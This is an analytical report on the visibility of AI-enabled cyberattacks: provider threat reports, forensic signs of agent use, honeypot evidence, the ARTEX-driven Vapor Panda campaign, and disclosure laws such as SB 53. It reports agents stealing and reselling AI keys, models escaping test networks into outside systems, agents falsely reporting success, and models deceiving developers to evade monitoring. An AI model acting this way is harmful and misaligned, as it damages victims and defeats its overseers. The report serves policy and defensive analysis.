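| Actors named | A group linked to Russia's Midnight Blizzard; suspected ShinyHunters affiliates; others by number | Russian and Iranian origin; ultimate operators not identified | Midnight Neptune, from North Korea | Mostly by country |
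| What others can check | Network addresses, malware names, code snippets | The front organisation's website, nearly 100 published articles | Names of malware and attack frameworks, an altered settings file | Known malware and compromised software packages |

OpenAI's October report contains no hacking case, and the main case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) was a Chinese influence campaign against American data centres. Comparing these reports with Anthropic's does not show that hackers prefer Claude. In October 2025, OpenAI had described hackers using ChatGPT, and a company that devotes a report to propaganda may still be banning hackers every week.

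The reports also draw on different evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on their own logs. Google can combine records from its Gemini models with investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, so it can sometimes see both the attacker's requests and the damage. Many of Microsoft's figures come from investigations of break-ins. Attackers got in through phishing in 23% of the intrusions its responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the figure covers all phishing and does not measure misuse of Microsoft's own AI services.

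These differences affect what the companies conclude about autonomous attacks. In September, Google said it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Almost a year earlier, Anthropic had described Claude carrying out most of an espionage campaign. The two accounts are compatible because humans approved the campaign's main steps. By November, Google had identified a framework called exploit_agent that analysed and exploited flaws with no human involved, and had linked it to activity against French websites.

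Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it partly credits their safeguards. The safeguards may have helped, but the general public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of the period, and the company's detectors could have missed some misuse.

Other developers publish much less. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba don't appear to have a comparable series of threat reports, although a report in Chinese could have gone largely unnoticed. Meta has reported for years on covert networks on Facebook and Instagram, but those reports aren't about the use of its AI models.

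Developers get no logs when users host models themselves, which explains part of the gap. But companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai also sell access to models on their own servers, where they could look for attacks and report what they find. Their silence doesn't show that attackers avoid these services.

### Why the counts can't be compared

OpenAI's and Anthropic's enforcement figures can't be meaningfully compared because they count different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and publicly reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, across many kinds of misuse. Anthropic's figure is 832 individual accounts banned for cyber misuse in about a year.

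One network can include thousands of accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic's September report accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. That one case involves more than six times as many accounts as all 832 cyber bans. A company could make its misuse figures look very large or very small by choosing whether to count accounts or networks.

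Comparing one company's counts over several years is safer but still unreliable. Anthropic used what it learned from the 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and extend its probes, so a rise in bans next year may partly reflect better detection. Its latest threat report covers seven kinds of harm over about nine months, so its case count can't be compared with that of a report covering less time or fewer harms. A count can also fall while attacks rise, for example if attackers stop using hosted models.

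A company that searches its usage records thoroughly tends to look worse than one that never searches, because it finds more cases to report. Companies could correct much of this distortion by publishing, along with their cases, how many sessions their detectors covered, how many they flagged, how many flags staff reviewed, and how many operations they confirmed. Anthropic gave figures of this kind when it searched its test transcripts for break-ins. These totals would let readers see whether a rise in cases came with a rise in searching, without revealing how the detectors work.

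### When an attack is split between companies

Even a diligent provider sees only the requests it receives. Google's September report describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write exploit scripts, draft phishing messages and fix errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation.

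Suppose someone asks one provider's model to fix a script, another's to polish an email, and a third's to sort a spreadsheet. Office workers and programmers make such requests all day. If the script scans a ministry's network, the email impersonates the ministry's help desk, and the spreadsheet holds stolen passwords, the three requests together are good evidence of an attack. But no single provider sees all three, and each would need a strong reason to investigate a request that looks harmless.

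Sharing information could help companies connect what each sees in its own usage records. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to do so in March 2025. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director, lists the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

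The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats to frontier models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it. An attempt to copy a model's hidden reasoning fits that definition well, but using a model to break into a hospital fits it less clearly. Members can still share a jailbreak or a suspicious network address from such an attack.

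Outsiders know very little about how much the members share. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. It gave no figures for the exchanges or for any attacks they helped stop. Meserole argues that such channels should "focus on signal rather than volume", which makes sense for security teams that already get too many alerts. A count of exchanges would be a poor measure of success, but the Forum could describe a few cases in which one company's warning led another to find an attack.

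One exchange of findings is public. In July 2026 OpenAI detected an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, involving 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. It disrupted the campaign by July 28 and later passed its findings to the Forum and to government channels. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but was not sure that all the operators belonged to one group. Because the campaign targeted OpenAI's own technology, the company had a commercial interest in stopping it, so the case doesn't show how readily companies share evidence of attacks on others.

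Competition law also limits what rivals can tell one another, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what it allows. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until then, if an attacker uses both a member's model and one from xAI, Mistral or a Chinese company, some of the evidence won't be shared through the Forum. Partly for this reason, some researchers propose a wider exchange run in the public interest.

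The channel is also not meant to inform the public, so members could share a great deal without outsiders learning anything. A Frontier Model Forum brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which typically runs one way, from companies to authorities.

### The privacy cost of looking harder

Closer monitoring affects everyone who uses a model, and almost none of them are attacking anyone. People write to chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets, and coding agents read whole company codebases. In the invented example of 100 million sessions, investigators who opened 5,000 randomly chosen flagged sessions would read about 4,950 innocent ones to find 47 that belonged to attacks. Doubling the number of investigators would double both figures.

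Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can learn about a user. The company concluded that two members of one Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It knew that one of them had been an intern at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another firm. Such details help investigators attribute an attack, but a provider could learn just as much about a journalist or a dissident, and a government could demand the records.

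Stored conversations are also worth stealing. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in late July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some members of OpenAI's community forum. They used Claude to exploit a flaw in the forum's software, and could then read those users' ChatGPT conversations. Hacktron was looking for flaws under a programme in which OpenAI pays people to report them. A criminal with the same access could have sold the conversations or used them for blackmail.

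Keeping fewer records for less time would limit that damage, but it would also make slow attacks harder to reconstruct. An investigator who discovers an espionage campaign in September may need the logs from June. A provider can reduce the intrusion by having software do the first search, letting staff open a conversation only after it has been flagged, and recording each time they open one. These rules protect users only if the company follows them, which users can't check any more easily than they can check a threat report.

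Monitoring can protect customers too. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Faster detection would have helped the key's owner as well as the victims. A provider could often spot this kind of theft from a sudden change in the volume or origin of requests, without anyone reading them.

The trade-off is harder to avoid for the conversations themselves. A hospital or law firm that is doing nothing illegal may still refuse to let a provider's staff read its files, and it can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, as attackers can.

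## What victims, investigators and network sensors see

When attackers run a model on their own machines, the remaining evidence is on the victims' computers, on the attackers' servers if anyone gets into them, and in decoys that attackers mistake for real targets. These sources can reveal attacks that used any kind of model, but investigators usually have to infer that a model was used.

### How investigators recognise AI

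The most direct sign of AI use in an attack is malware that contacts a model. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, which sends requests to a language model for new code during an attack. An investigator who finds such requests in a program can be nearly certain that its author meant it to use AI.

Their absence proves little, because attackers can keep the model elsewhere. In November 2026 the security firm Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which the model ran on the attackers' server. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received.

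Investigators also look for signs that a model wrote an attacker's code. In November 2025 an attacker took about eight minutes to gain administrator control of an organisation's account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The security firm Sysdig concluded that a language model had probably written the attacker's script, because of its comments, its thorough error handling and how quickly it appeared. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) lists more clues: account numbers made of consecutive digits, a session named "claude-session", and a link to a code repository that doesn't exist.

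The missing repository is probably the best clue, since models often invent such things. The others are weaker because careful programmers also comment their code and handle errors, someone copying an example from a manual might leave in the placeholder numbers, and anyone can type "claude".

Named attack tools leave clearer traces. ARTEX, which a Chinese developer released in late July 2026 for testing network security, gives AI agents a set of hacking tools and coordinates their work. The security firm CrowdStrike recommends searching for commands that contain "artx" or "artex" and for a folder named "artx5v", according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). These traces are strong evidence that someone ran ARTEX, but they don't identify the model, which the user chooses. A hired security tester could also leave them, and an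 attacker can change the names. Modified versions of ARTEX already exist, such as AntiFox, which TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes.

Speed is the sign investigators mention most often. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike puts a human intruder's typical maximum at 40 commands an hour and says ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026). One command every 2.4 seconds rules out a person typing, but ordinary scripts have worked that fast for decades, so speed alone doesn't establish that a model chose the commands.

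AWS could tell the two apart when an intruder entered one of its decoys, because the decoy offered tools that the intruder had presumably never seen. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that the intruder used the right tool to steal planted credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

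AWS concluded with only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script could not have used tools it wasn't written for. This reasoning would fail if an attacker had visited the decoy before and written a script for it. Attackers who know what investigators look for can also add pauses and typing errors to make an agent look human.

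Sysdig and AWS express their confidence in words and give no error rates. Measuring them would require a set of intrusions in which AI's role was already known. Error rates matter a great deal while most intrusions don't involve agents. As an invented example, suppose one intrusion in ten uses an agent and a certain sign appears in 60% of those. If the sign also appears in 5% of the other intrusions, an investigator who concludes that an agent was involved whenever it appears will be right 57% of the time. If it appears in 1% of the others, the investigator will be right 87% of the time.

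### When the attacker's own files survive

Investigators don't need to rely on such signs if they can read the attacker's files. Check Point Research, a security company's research team, monitored the infrastructure that an attacker was using to develop malware called VoidLink. According to the essay on visibility, the team used internal documents and code to reconstruct how and when the attacker had used AI. The team could not have learned this from the finished malware.

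In another case, the firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions, permissions file and project folder for Claude Code. The files established that the attacker had used AI and which product it was.

An attacker's files are less reliable about results. The NadMesh botnet, a network of hijacked machines, searches the internet for exposed AI services and steals the credentials stored on them. Researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin captured its operator's dashboard in July 2026. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) points out that the dashboard showed 17,700 total deployments of the malware but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours. At least one of those figures must be wrong or measure something else.

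### The DeepSeek attacks in 14 countries

The most detailed case of autumn 2026 also relied on the attackers' own records. On October 29, CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group linked to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The attacks lasted 11 days and came from a single ARTEX controller. Targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

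CrowdStrike found that the agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. It had recovered transcripts of their work, in which the operator's Chinese-language orders were labeled "human instruction". CrowdStrike probably identified DeepSeek from these transcripts too, because a command that reaches a victim's machine looks the same whichever model generated it. Even with the transcripts, it couldn't identify a second commercial model that the group used.

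The transcripts also show how much the human contributed. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file taken from the organisation's mail server in 2022, which contained authentication keys that had probably never been changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. An investigator with evidence only from the mail server might have concluded that the agent found the keys itself.

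The number of victims is much less certain than the method. The safer lower bound is nine, the number of organisations in which CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active. CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop it had moderate confidence that about 140 of the targets, or 70%, were confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion. Two weeks later, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the group had breached about 140 targets, without those caveats.

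The operator told the agents to find Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's monitoring software. If attackers avoid the machines that CrowdStrike monitors, its records will omit much of what they do and will probably underrepresent the more careful attackers.

DeepSeek's usage records might not have filled the gap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own computers to save money, since a single intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens.

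Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek is popular with ARTEX users. In an alert of November 13, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, with DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models well ahead. It attributed their popularity to their ability, their low cost and a lack of visible safeguards when users described the work as a security test. However, Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the alert only summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents.

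Internet scans give some idea of how widely people use ARTEX. The scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet. About a tenth of them also ran another tool common in attacks, and some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers. The scan misses operators who took the basic precaution of hiding the panel.

### What officials counted in autumn 2026

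Three governments published warnings or figures that autumn, and press reports often cite these together as evidence of a wave of AI attacks. The warnings and figures differ in how much they rely on counts and how directly their evidence concerns AI.

| Source | What it counted | What it said or others inferred about AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), November 24 | "Several" incidents since September, with no total | Attackers used AI tools built for security testing, and such attacks had risen markedly |
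| Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, October | 830 reports of unauthorised access in 16 days, against fewer than 200 a month from April to June | The count doesn't record AI use; commentators think AI helped in many cases |
| FBI, December 5 | No count | Attackers used AI at several stages of intrusions, with limited human involvement |

The NCSC described "a marked rise" in these attacks. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), organisations in various sectors had reported attackers combining agent tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers exploited old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords,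 rather than new flaws.

The NCSC has fairly direct evidence that AI was involved, because it tied the incidents to a particular kind of tool, but it has little evidence for the size of the increase. Its annual figures can't serve as a baseline because they cover the year to August 31, just before the rise began, and don't separate out incidents involving AI. In that year the centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

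CrowdStrike reported about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Part of that growth may be because investigators are getting better at recognizing these attacks. Reports of attackers using ARTEX began to appear around the start of October, and once investigators know a tool's name and the traces it leaves, they find it in cases they would earlier have attributed to an ordinary script. But ARTEX had only existed since July, so much of the increase in its use must be real.

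Japan, by contrast, has good counts but little evidence about AI. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives 212 reports for July, 235 for August, 303 for September and 830 for October 1 to 16. The daily rate therefore rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. The figures exclude financial and telecom companies.

AI is only one possible explanation for such a jump. *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, says many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools. It also notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, each of which may have to file a report. Companies must report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so an October report may concern an earlier attack. Early in the month, Jiji Press's *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* said only that AI "may be contributing".

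A separate count also shows an increase, but a smaller one. TRT Haber's *Financial Times: Japon şirketlerine yönelik veri ihlalleri artış gösteriyor* cites a Japanese research institute that recorded 193 reported cyber incidents in October, 138% more than in September and over four times the June figure. Attacks on Japanese companies very probably rose sharply, but neither count shows how much of the rise was due to AI. To find out, someone would have to examine a random sample of the 830 cases for the signs of AI use that investigators look for.

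Comparisons with earlier years can also mislead. Japan received 19,417 reports of personal data breaches in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. Many involved hospitals giving documents to the wrong patient or companies misdirecting credit cards, and only 1,256 were in the category that reached 830 in half of October.

The FBI's December 5 warning about hackers using AI to automate attacks contains no figures. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The warning followed break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. *The New York Times* reported that officials increasingly suspected China-affiliated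 hackers who had used ARTEX. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it. The FBI may well have strong evidence from these cases, but it has published none that an outsider could check.

### Deciding what counts as an AI attack

Even when investigators know how an attack unfolded, experts can disagree about what part AI played. Suppose thieves rob a company mostly by hand but also hijack one of its AI tools. One expert might call this an AI attack and another an ordinary theft.

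More forensic work might not resolve this disagreement, which is partly about what to count. The theft would be included in a count of attacks in which an AI system played any role, but not in a count of attacks that attackers carried out with their own AI. If the theft was large enough, the choice between these definitions could largely determine an estimate of the losses AI has caused.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had DeepSeek choose targets, find their weaknesses and begin attacks without human help. The confirmed damage, however, came from weaknesses the hacker exploited by hand. It would be accurate to call this an autonomous AI campaign, though crediting the AI with the break-ins would be misleading.

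### Decoys and criminal forums

Decoys, also called honeypots, avoid some of these problems because researchers control them and can record everything an intruder does. They have no legitimate users, so almost any visit is suspicious. The largest published study is by AWS, whose MadPot network has tens of thousands of decoys and records about 2 billion interactions a day.

Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) summarises 12 months of AWS data. Attempts to exploit known flaws in popular AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, an increase of about 800%, compared with about 80% for other technologies. The median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

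These figures count attacks on AI systems, whether or not an AI carried them out. An ordinary script can scan the internet for badly protected AI servers, and the growing number of such servers gives attackers a reason to look for them. The study's best evidence of an attack by a model is the single intruder that performed 94 actions.

A smaller experiment has the same limitation. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the blogger hrbrmstr describes six rented machines that posed as a web crawler called GrokBot and stole 53 planted AWS credentials from a network of decoys over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to run the cheapest model on Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, with the stolen credentials. The experiment is good evidence of demand for stolen access to models, but a simple program could have done everything the machines did.

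Amazon's decoys produced much richer evidence between October 3 and November 5. Some posed as services providing access to language models, and ARTEX agents sent them requests that contained the agents' working memory, so Amazon could read the kind of record that normally only a model provider has. In the largest campaign, agents stole keys to AI services, checked that they worked and used them to pay for the search for more keys. The operators told the agents not to attack targets in mainland China.

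The agents' memory listed hundreds of targets, but Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* (2026) reports that Amazon couldn't verify every outcome the agents described. Because models sometimes produce false reports of success, investigators have to check whether the attack on each listed organisation succeeded.

Decoys mainly attract attackers who scan the whole internet. A spy who wants one particular ministry's files has no reason to visit them. Some attackers also recognise decoys. For example, the NadMesh botnet stops attacking any machine that absorbs ten attempts to install its malware without returning a result. It may therefore stop attacking a decoy that is good at containing malware, and the researchers who run the decoy may think the attacks have ended altogether.

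Dupont and colleagues analysed discussions about AI that took place on criminal forums and in chats between January and July 2025. According to the essay on visibility, they found that criminals argued over which models to adopt and generally doubted that AI helped with attacks.

That was a reasonable view at the time, but it is weak evidence about late 2026. The discussions ended a year before ARTEX appeared, and they also predate the models that first completed AISI's simulated network attack. Forum posts also measure opinion, which may be uninformed, and skilled groups seldom discuss their methods there. Repeating the study with the same forums and method could show whether the sceptics have changed their minds.

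### What these sources miss, and where they agree with provider logs

Most attacks never reach an investigator who could recognise AI. The US Justice Department puts the reporting rate for cybercrime in general at 15%, and British figures also suggest a large gap between attacks and reports. In one year, the NCSC's warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, while the centre received 1,831 reports. Some alerts were probably false alarms, but many victims evidently don't report intrusions or don't know about them until someone tells them.

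Many reported attacks get only a brief investigation. A company that has restored its systems may see little value in paying to find out whether a person or a model typed the commands. Specialists can also fail to establish how an attack happened. The security firm Arctic Wolf examined attacks in which hackers used AntiFox to search for passwords, but in some cases couldn't determine how the hackers first got in.

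Skilled attackers are the hardest to observe because they can delete logs, work slowly and avoid tools that leave known traces. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for their own intelligence needs. If they run those models privately and leave little evidence on the victim's network, neither provider logs nor forensic work will reveal AI's role. The best-documented AI attacks therefore probably come from attackers who were careless or in a hurry.

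Provider logs can fill some of these gaps, but a provider may see only part of an operation. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek for planning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Anthropic could have seen the commands but would have had to guess at much of the plan. In the attack that Sysdig investigated, the intruder checked that the victim's AWS account kept no log of requests to AI models, then ran Claude and other models through it.

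Where both sources cover similar attacks, they largely agree. In Anthropic's 2025 espionage case and CrowdStrike's 2026 one, humans chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, while agents did most of the technical work. The agents relied mainly on familiar techniques, and their advantage came from speed and working on many targets at once. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because Anthropic was reading its own customers' requests, while CrowdStrike was investigating a group that used mostly DeepSeek.

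They also agree that attackers need less skill than before. Anthropic studied the 832 accounts it had banned and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents, not in their technical skill. Amazon's CJ Moses describes an investigation of a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, and presents the case as an example of what unsophisticated attackers can now do.

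The sources don't show which models attackers use most. Anthropic's records cover only Claude, and the FBI's finding about DeepSeek comes from ARTEX installations that investigators could examine. An attacker who uses a different tool and hides it well would appear in neither.

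## What disclosure laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish some safety information and report the most serious incidents to state officials, and the European Union has its own law. These laws cover part of what developers used to disclose only by choice. But the state laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that most of the 2026 break-ins probably don't qualify, and officials must keep most of the reports they receive confidential.

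### Four laws compared

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required outside safety audits, a "kill switch" and clearer legal liability for harm, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

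New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its own AI safety law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require yearly outside audits of large developers.

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets broad duties for the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

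The state laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
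|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What is published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed |
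| What only officials receive | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Full framework, model reports, incident reports |
| Reportable incident | Death or injury in some cases, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | The same | The same | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
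| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Internal use | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | A model never meant for the market may fall outside |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
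| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| First yearly incident summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 | None specified |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. The texts support the first view on incidents, since all three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. A break-in that falls outside California's definition therefore falls outside the other two.

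The duty to publish is fairly easy to meet. For each new model, a developer must state basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes this information is enough. The state laws don't specifically require developers to report the number of attempts behind a cyber score or the state of the safeguards during the test.

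The timing rule is more demanding because developers must publish the information by the time they release the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both came out without a timely safety report. Similar releases would now break California's law if the models exceeded the computing threshold.

The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives legal force to one assumption behind unravelling, that sellers can't lie. But readers still can't verify that a developer has reported everything it knows, and companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

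The laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, compared with up to $600 million in the EU. Smaller companies that build frontier models must also report incidents, but the state laws penalize only large developers for failing to report.

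The audit in the Illinois act is the strongest check in the three state laws. Auditors will see unredacted documents, they can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. However, they will check whether the developer followed the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section of the act. An auditor might notice an unreported break-in while checking whether the developer followed its own framework, but the act doesn't require auditors to look for one.

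### A break-in under SB 53

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skills on a network it believes is closed. The model finds an open connection, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the victim spends $200,000 on repairs.

SB 53 applies if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, including any later fine-tuning, whether or not the model has been released. The developer then has to decide whether the break-in is one of four kinds of critical safety incident.

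| Kind of incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No: the act sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | No |
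| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

Unsupervised cyberattacks are among the conduct the act associates with catastrophic risk, so the break-in is the right type of event. But the damage would have to be 5,000 times greater to reach the threshold.

Only the rule on deception might apply, and whether it does depends on how the model got out. A model that uses a connection someone left open by mistake, as in Irregular's tests, hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The case for reporting is stronger if the model hid its activity from the company's monitors. Even then, the developer could argue that the incident did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

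The act also exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply, though a company's lawyers might argue that it does.

If the developer decides that the break-in qualifies, it has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act doesn't require the developer to tell the company its model broke into.

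The deadline also gives the developer no reason to look for incidents, because the 15 days start only when it finds one. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. If that incident had qualified, a report in August would still have been on time.

The public would learn very little about an incident, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and governor with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the office reviewed an incident just after issuing one report, the next would be about a year away.

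If the developer decides that the break-in isn't a critical safety incident, officials may never hear of it. Members of the public can also report incidents, but a victim would first have to discover the intrusion and learn that an AI model was responsible. California's first summary could therefore list no such incidents for a year in which models from four developers broke into outside systems.

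The EU's code comes closest to covering the example. Its signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. But a developer could argue that the breach wasn't serious, or that a research prototype it never meant to sell falls outside the act. Any report would also go to officials, not the public.

### What outsiders can see of compliance

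Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and released its system card on time. The law keeps incident reports and the required summaries of risk from internal use confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has submitted them.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and officials verify the companies' claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

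So far, officials are better able to receive information than to check it. They rely on what companies, employees and the public tell them, and on the attorney general's ability to investigate and sue. SB 53 doesn't give them the power to test models or inspect a developer's computers.

*Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the paper's writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

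California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much an investigation can add to what a company discloses publicly. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026, and sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

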